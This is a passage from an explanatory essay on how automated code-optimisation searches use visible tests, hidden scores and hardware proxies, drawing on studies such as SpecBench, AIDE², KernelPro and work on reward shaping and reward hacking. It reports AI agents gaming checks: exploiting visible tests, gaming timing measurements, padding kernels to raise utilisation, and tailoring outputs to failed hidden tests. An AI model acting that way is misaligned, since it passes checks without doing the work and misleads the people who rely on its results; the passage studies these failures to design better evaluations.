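Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but broke when combined. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results couldn't find columns that another feature had added. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore measures unfinished work as well as cheating, and a filter on visible tests accepts both.

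All the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was narrower for stronger models and wider for larger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide.

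Zhao and colleagues also compared three search methods, including one modelled on autoresearch that always keeps the version with the best visible score. Its effect depended on the agent. With OpenAI's Codex, keeping the best version produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, tree search had the largest gap, and keeping the best version gave better hidden results. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three methods. Over the course of a search, the typical gap grew less when the system kept the best version than with the other methods, but it never reached zero. Keeping the best version preserves real progress if the visible tests reflect the goal, but otherwise it preserves an exploit.

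Better visible tests help in some cases. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop equals about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others.

Even a large test suite can miss a whole category of behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision that passes a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so a filter based on it could not have detected this problem.

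A stricter filter can require a proof. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) accepts a rewrite only if Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms that it equals the original for every input. The check runs in a fresh copy of the project so the agent can't change the original or add convenient assumptions. A table of stored answers would fail because it is wrong for any input it doesn't contain. The proof doesn't cover speed, which still needs timing, and it relies on the compiler. This filter would also be hard to apply to many GPU kernels, because rounding often makes their outputs differ from the original's.

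### Accepting changes on a hidden score

AIDE², the self-rewriting system from Srikanth and colleagues, uses a hidden score as its filter. Its research agent sees only a public score for each task it works on. The system then grades the agent's solutions on private data, and a rewrite of the agent replaces the current version only if it improves the average private grade.

In the main run, the system tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score, so a filter on that score would have accepted them. Some may have exploited the public score, and others may have done well on it by luck.

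The private grade is also noisy, and the rule has no minimum gain. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, while the seven accepted rewrites added about 0.011 each on average. They warn that a rewrite accepted by mistake becomes the basis for all later rewrites. The number of accepted rewrites is also weak evidence of progress, because 99 worthless rewrites would have produced about four acceptances by chance, and the three runs accepted seven, four and two.

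One accepted rewrite tried to guard against lucky scores by subtracting a penalty from each candidate's score when the agent chose which solution to submit. The penalty grew with the candidate's distance from the median of the top candidates. The researchers replayed the rule on later runs and found that it had never changed a choice, because it left the candidates in the same order. Suppose the median speedup is 1.10, two candidates score 1.20 and 1.30, and the penalty is half the distance from the median. Their scores become 1.15 and 1.20, and the second still wins. To change the choice, the rule would need information besides the score, such as how many times the harness had timed each candidate, since a speedup of 1.30 from one noisy run may deserve less trust than 1.20 from twenty.

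The better evidence that AIDE² improved comes from four benchmarks that the system did not use when deciding which rewrites to accept. The final agent beat the starting version on all four, for example by 1,790 points to 1,536 on ALE-Bench. After step 47, the system accepted two more rewrites because they raised the private grade. The step 47 version still scored slightly higher than the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, though by margins small enough to be chance.

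## Using proxies to guide the search but not to choose the winner

A proxy such as memory utilisation can help guide the search, which means deciding which code the model revises next and what information it gets about that code. The choice of which finished candidate the user receives should depend only on the goal, which here is measured run time among correct candidates.

### Proxies show where to look

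Run time alone often gives a search little direction. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that gives no reward to code that is incorrect or no faster than the original. In its hypothetical example, a program that does nothing and a program with all the right logic but a small syntax error both earn zero, although the second is a much better starting point. Two kernels can also be equally slow for different reasons, and profiler readings can tell them apart by showing what limits each one. Despite its weaknesses, OptiML's ablation also suggests that proxies helped its search.

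### Any weight on a proxy can reverse a ranking

Suppose a system ranks its finalists by this score, with utilisation written as a fraction:

score = ln(speedup) + w × utilisation

If kernel X is 2% faster than kernel Y, but Y's utilisation is 30 percentage points higher, Y wins whenever w, the weight on utilisation, is above about 0.066. A smaller weight keeps X ahead, but it can still reverse the order of two kernels that are closer in speed. Only a weight of zero prevents this for every pair.

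Lowering the weight on utilisation reduces the possible slowdown. Utilisation runs from 0 to 1, so at w = 0.1 the winner can take up to 10.5% longer than the fastest finalist, and at w = 0.001 only 0.1% longer. A weight that small does almost no harm, but it also barely affects the choice, so there is little reason to keep it.

A search has few finalists, so when the measured times of two finalists differ by less than the timing error, the harness can time them again to find out which is faster. The best argument for keeping a proxy in the final score is that a steadier reading, such as the instruction count, may be a better clue than times that close. This would matter if the harness could time each finalist only once.

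### The search still decides what exists

A final ranking, however accurate, can select only from the candidates the search has produced. Suppose one branch contains padded kernels with high utilisation, and another contains a slow kernel that two more edits would make the fastest of all. If the search follows the proxy and uses every remaining attempt on the padded branch, it will never produce the fastest kernel.

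This objection is correct, but a proxy does less harm when it only guides the search than when it also affects selection. A search that ranks by run time returns the fastest correct candidate it timed, apart from timing error. If the baseline is one of those candidates, a search badly misled by the proxy returns the baseline, and only the computation is wasted.

To measure how much the proxy helps guide the search, developers can also run the search with and without it for the same number of GPU hours, pick each run's winner by run time, and compare the two winners. If the proxy also helped choose the winner, the comparison would mix the benefit of using it for guidance with the harm of using it for selection. Reserving some attempts for branches chosen by run time alone partly protects the search against a bad proxy.

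### Bonuses that cancel

In reinforcement learning, shaping means giving an agent extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster, but the agent can learn the wrong behaviour from them. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. There is a well-known method for adding such rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

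Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s the agent can be in. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns this bonus:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the bonus is just the change in potential. A rider who gains 3 points by moving forward loses 3 by moving back, so riding in circles earns nothing extra.

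The same cancellation happens on any route. Over N steps with γ = 1, the bonuses add up to:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these potentials cancel. The starting potential is the same for all routes, so it can't affect their ranking. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form preserve the best behaviour, and that any other bonus may change it unless the environment meets further conditions.

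*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential of the final state can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In one example, an agent can finish in a state with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If γ is 1 and the start has a potential of 0, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to go to the state with no true reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever the earlier bonuses added.

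In a code search, each kernel can be a state and each edit a step. Suppose the potential is utilisation and the baseline's utilisation is 50%. One chain of edits raises it to 60% and then to 80%, for a total bonus of 0.30. Another chain ends in a faster kernel with a utilisation of 40%, for a total bonus of −0.10. The slower kernel therefore has an advantage of 0.40 that is unrelated to speed. If the final potential is set to zero, both chains total −0.50, and run time alone decides between them.

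Bhattacharjee and colleagues call OptiML's proxy sum "a shaping signal (not a substitute for time)". Its utilisation parts have the form of a potential difference, since each subtracts the baseline's reading from the candidate's. But the candidate's reading stays in the total reward as the uncancelled final term that Grześ warned about, and OptiML uses that total to pick the final kernel.

The theorem applies to agents that maximise the sum of their rewards, but a code search needs only one good kernel, so Ou and colleagues define the return as the best reward reached at any step. The bonuses don't cancel in a maximum, because the highest score may occur halfway along a chain, where the potential still affects it. The theorem also doesn't cover how long the search will take, so a poor potential can waste all the attempts in a short search.

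### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Potential-based shaping concerns a bonus added to the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy instead of the true reward. They compare policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. A policy's value is the average reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which:

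true value of A < true value of B, and proxy value of A > proxy value of B

One of their examples is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse plan above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

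Their main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. For example, suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which kernels are best and worst, and both are rescaled to score these 1 and 0. A middling kernel has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.8. A model that writes the best kernel 70% of the time and the worst kernel otherwise averages 0.7 on both. The true reward ranks this model above one that always writes the middling kernel, while the proxy ranks it below. Some mixture of the best and worst kernels will cause such a reversal unless the two rewards agree exactly on the middling kernel.

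Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither a constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The finalists of a search are a finite set, and a filter that passes every kernel faster than the baseline is such a proxy. It gives a 6 ms kernel and an 8 ms kernel the same score if both beat the baseline, but it never ranks the slower one first. Utilisation has no such guarantee. A developer would need the run times to check that it orders a particular list correctly, and could then rank the kernels by run time instead.

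The same pass-or-fail measure becomes hackable when it is used to train a model, because training compares averages. A model that always achieves a speedup of 1.01 passes every time, so it scores higher than a model that doubles the speed on half its attempts and only matches the baseline on the rest. The second model passes half the time, although its average speedup is 1.5. Fast_1 is a measure of this kind, and lazy optimisation can raise it.

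Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find that pair or the loss would be tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that hacking should count only when the true reward falls below a threshold. For code search, the baseline's speed would be a natural threshold. Skalse and colleagues suggest using a learned reward to help find a policy, then validating that policy before anyone uses it. Under either definition, this advice fits the division between guiding the search and choosing the winner.

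### Giving the readings to the model as text

The simplest way to use hardware readings without including them in the score is to put them in the prompt. *Less Is More* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoProfiler, a system that learns which readings to collect for each kernel. It first measures processor and memory utilisation, then uses a decision tree to choose what else to measure. A language model uses the results to rewrite the kernel once. During training, another model proposes changes to the tree, and the system accepts a change only if it raises the average measured speedup gain by more than a set margin.

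The team compared five ways of choosing the readings on 48 kernels:

| Readings in the prompt | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 1.197 |
| A random set | 1.215 |
| The best fixed set | 1.314 |
| The set chosen by AutoProfiler | 1.379 |
| The best set for each kernel, chosen after testing | 1.573 |

In a separate test, four learned readings gave a speedup of 1.370, two gave 1.299, six gave 1.261 and eight gave 1.231. The larger sets were the four learned readings plus others drawn at random, so the result shows that irrelevant readings distract the model, but a well-chosen set of eight might still beat four. The last row of the table is probably too optimistic as a target, because picking the best of several results for each kernel favours lucky results.

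Results from KernelPro, the system in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, are stronger evidence that profiler readings can mislead the model. On 42 KernelBench tasks, KernelPro averaged a speedup of 3.35× with no profiler feedback and 1.77× when the prompt listed about 50 raw counters. When 15 diagnostic programs turned the counters into specific advice, the speedup rose to 4.00×. The developers found that, given raw counters, the model tried to improve readings that had no effect on run time.

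So a model can optimise for a proxy even when it gets no reward for doing so. The padded kernels it writes are too slow to be selected, but they use up attempts. Even expert advice is often unhelpful. KernelPro's most reliable diagnostic, which detects when a kernel has run out of registers, led to an improvement of more than 1.5 times in 18% of the cases where it gave advice. Advice to load data in larger pieces did so in 4% of cases.

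### Ranking goals in strict order

Sometimes a hardware reading stands for something the user really wants, such as lower energy use. A strict order lets it decide only between candidates that are equally fast. KernelPro's developers describe their energy-aware reward this way, but implement it as a sum:

reward = ln(speedup) + ε × ln(energy reduction)

Here ε is a small positive number. If it were 0.01, a kernel that used half as much energy as another would gain 0.007 in reward, enough to outscore the other kernel even if that one were up to 0.7% faster. The formula therefore gives speed much more weight than energy, but not strict priority.

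A strict order is awkward too, because two measured times are almost never equal, so energy would almost never count. Treating times within 1% as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose kernels A, B and C take 100, 100.8 and 101.6 microseconds, and C uses the least energy and A the most. B beats A on energy, C beats B on energy, and A beats C on speed. A better rule is to find the fastest kernel, keep every candidate whose time is within 1% of its time, and choose the one that uses the least energy.

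KernelPro estimates energy from counters. It assigns some energy to each byte moved to or from main memory and each instruction executed, and adds more for inefficient memory access. Redundant work therefore worsens a kernel's score on this proxy, even when it takes no extra time.

In a preliminary test on the Swish activation function, searches with and without the energy term both reached a speedup of 2.52. The energy-aware kernel used 1,802 millijoules and the other used 2,038, a saving of 11.6%. The energy-aware kernel compiled to 56 instructions instead of 216, mainly because it used fast approximate division instead of accurate division. It passed a correctness test that allowed errors of about 0.01, but a user who needs more precision might not accept the trade. An energy reward therefore adds to the incentive to sacrifice accuracy within the error limits. The experiment covered only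 Swish.

### Forecasting the run time

A search can also use a proxy to decide which candidates to measure. Khan, Chen and colleagues (*GPU Forecasters*, 2026) had language models read a kernel and assign probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. They propose accepting the confident forecasts and measuring the uncertain cases on a GPU.

In an experiment with a real search, the system generated four times as many candidates as usual, ranked them by forecast speedup, and measured only the top quarter. An ordinary search made the same number of measurements for comparison. The search with forecasts found a faster kernel on three of six tasks, did about equally well on one, and was behind by about 5% and 7% on the other two.

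In the experiment, every candidate that could win had a measured run time, so a wrong forecast could only cause the search to miss a good kernel. If confident forecasts replaced measurements, as proposed, a slow kernel could score well if the model wrongly forecast that it would be fast. Code that imitates well-known optimisations might game the forecasts in this way without any intent to deceive. A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of four models at ranking kernels, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy least well.

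Guiding the search with a proxy risks missing good kernels. Before extra training, the forecaster used in the search tended to underrate kernels that were more than four times as fast as the reference. These are the most important candidates to find, so it would be sensible to measure a few low-ranked kernels at random.

### Rewarding speed only when the code is correct

The last option uses no hardware readings and rewards speed only in correct code. Chambon and colleagues compared several such rewards by training a seven-billion-parameter model to write CPU code for programming contests. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were correct, and the share that were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution.

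| Reward during training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Points for correctness plus points for speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Pass or fail for being both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Correctness required, then graded points for speed | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

Adding points for speed to points for correctness let fast but wrong programs earn part of the reward, and correctness fell by 11 percentage points. Rewarding speed only in correct programs avoided this. Pass-or-fail credit also worked better than graded credit, probably because small timing errors changed the graded reward but seldom turned a pass into a fail. To pass, a program had to rank among the fastest 30% of human solutions, so a trivial gain over a slow baseline would not have been enough.

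Using measured speedup in place of a model's own judgement removes the reward for high utilisation, but agents still have an incentive to game the timing, as those in *SOL-ExecBench* did. Some risk of reward hacking therefore remains, although KernelPro's developers say that using measured speedup eliminates it.

Tests can also become less reliable during a search, because each round of feedback gives the model more information about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a model learns which hidden tests its kernel failed, it can adjust the output for those inputs without fixing the underlying bug. The finalists should therefore run on inputs the search has never used, for the same reason that they need fresh timings.
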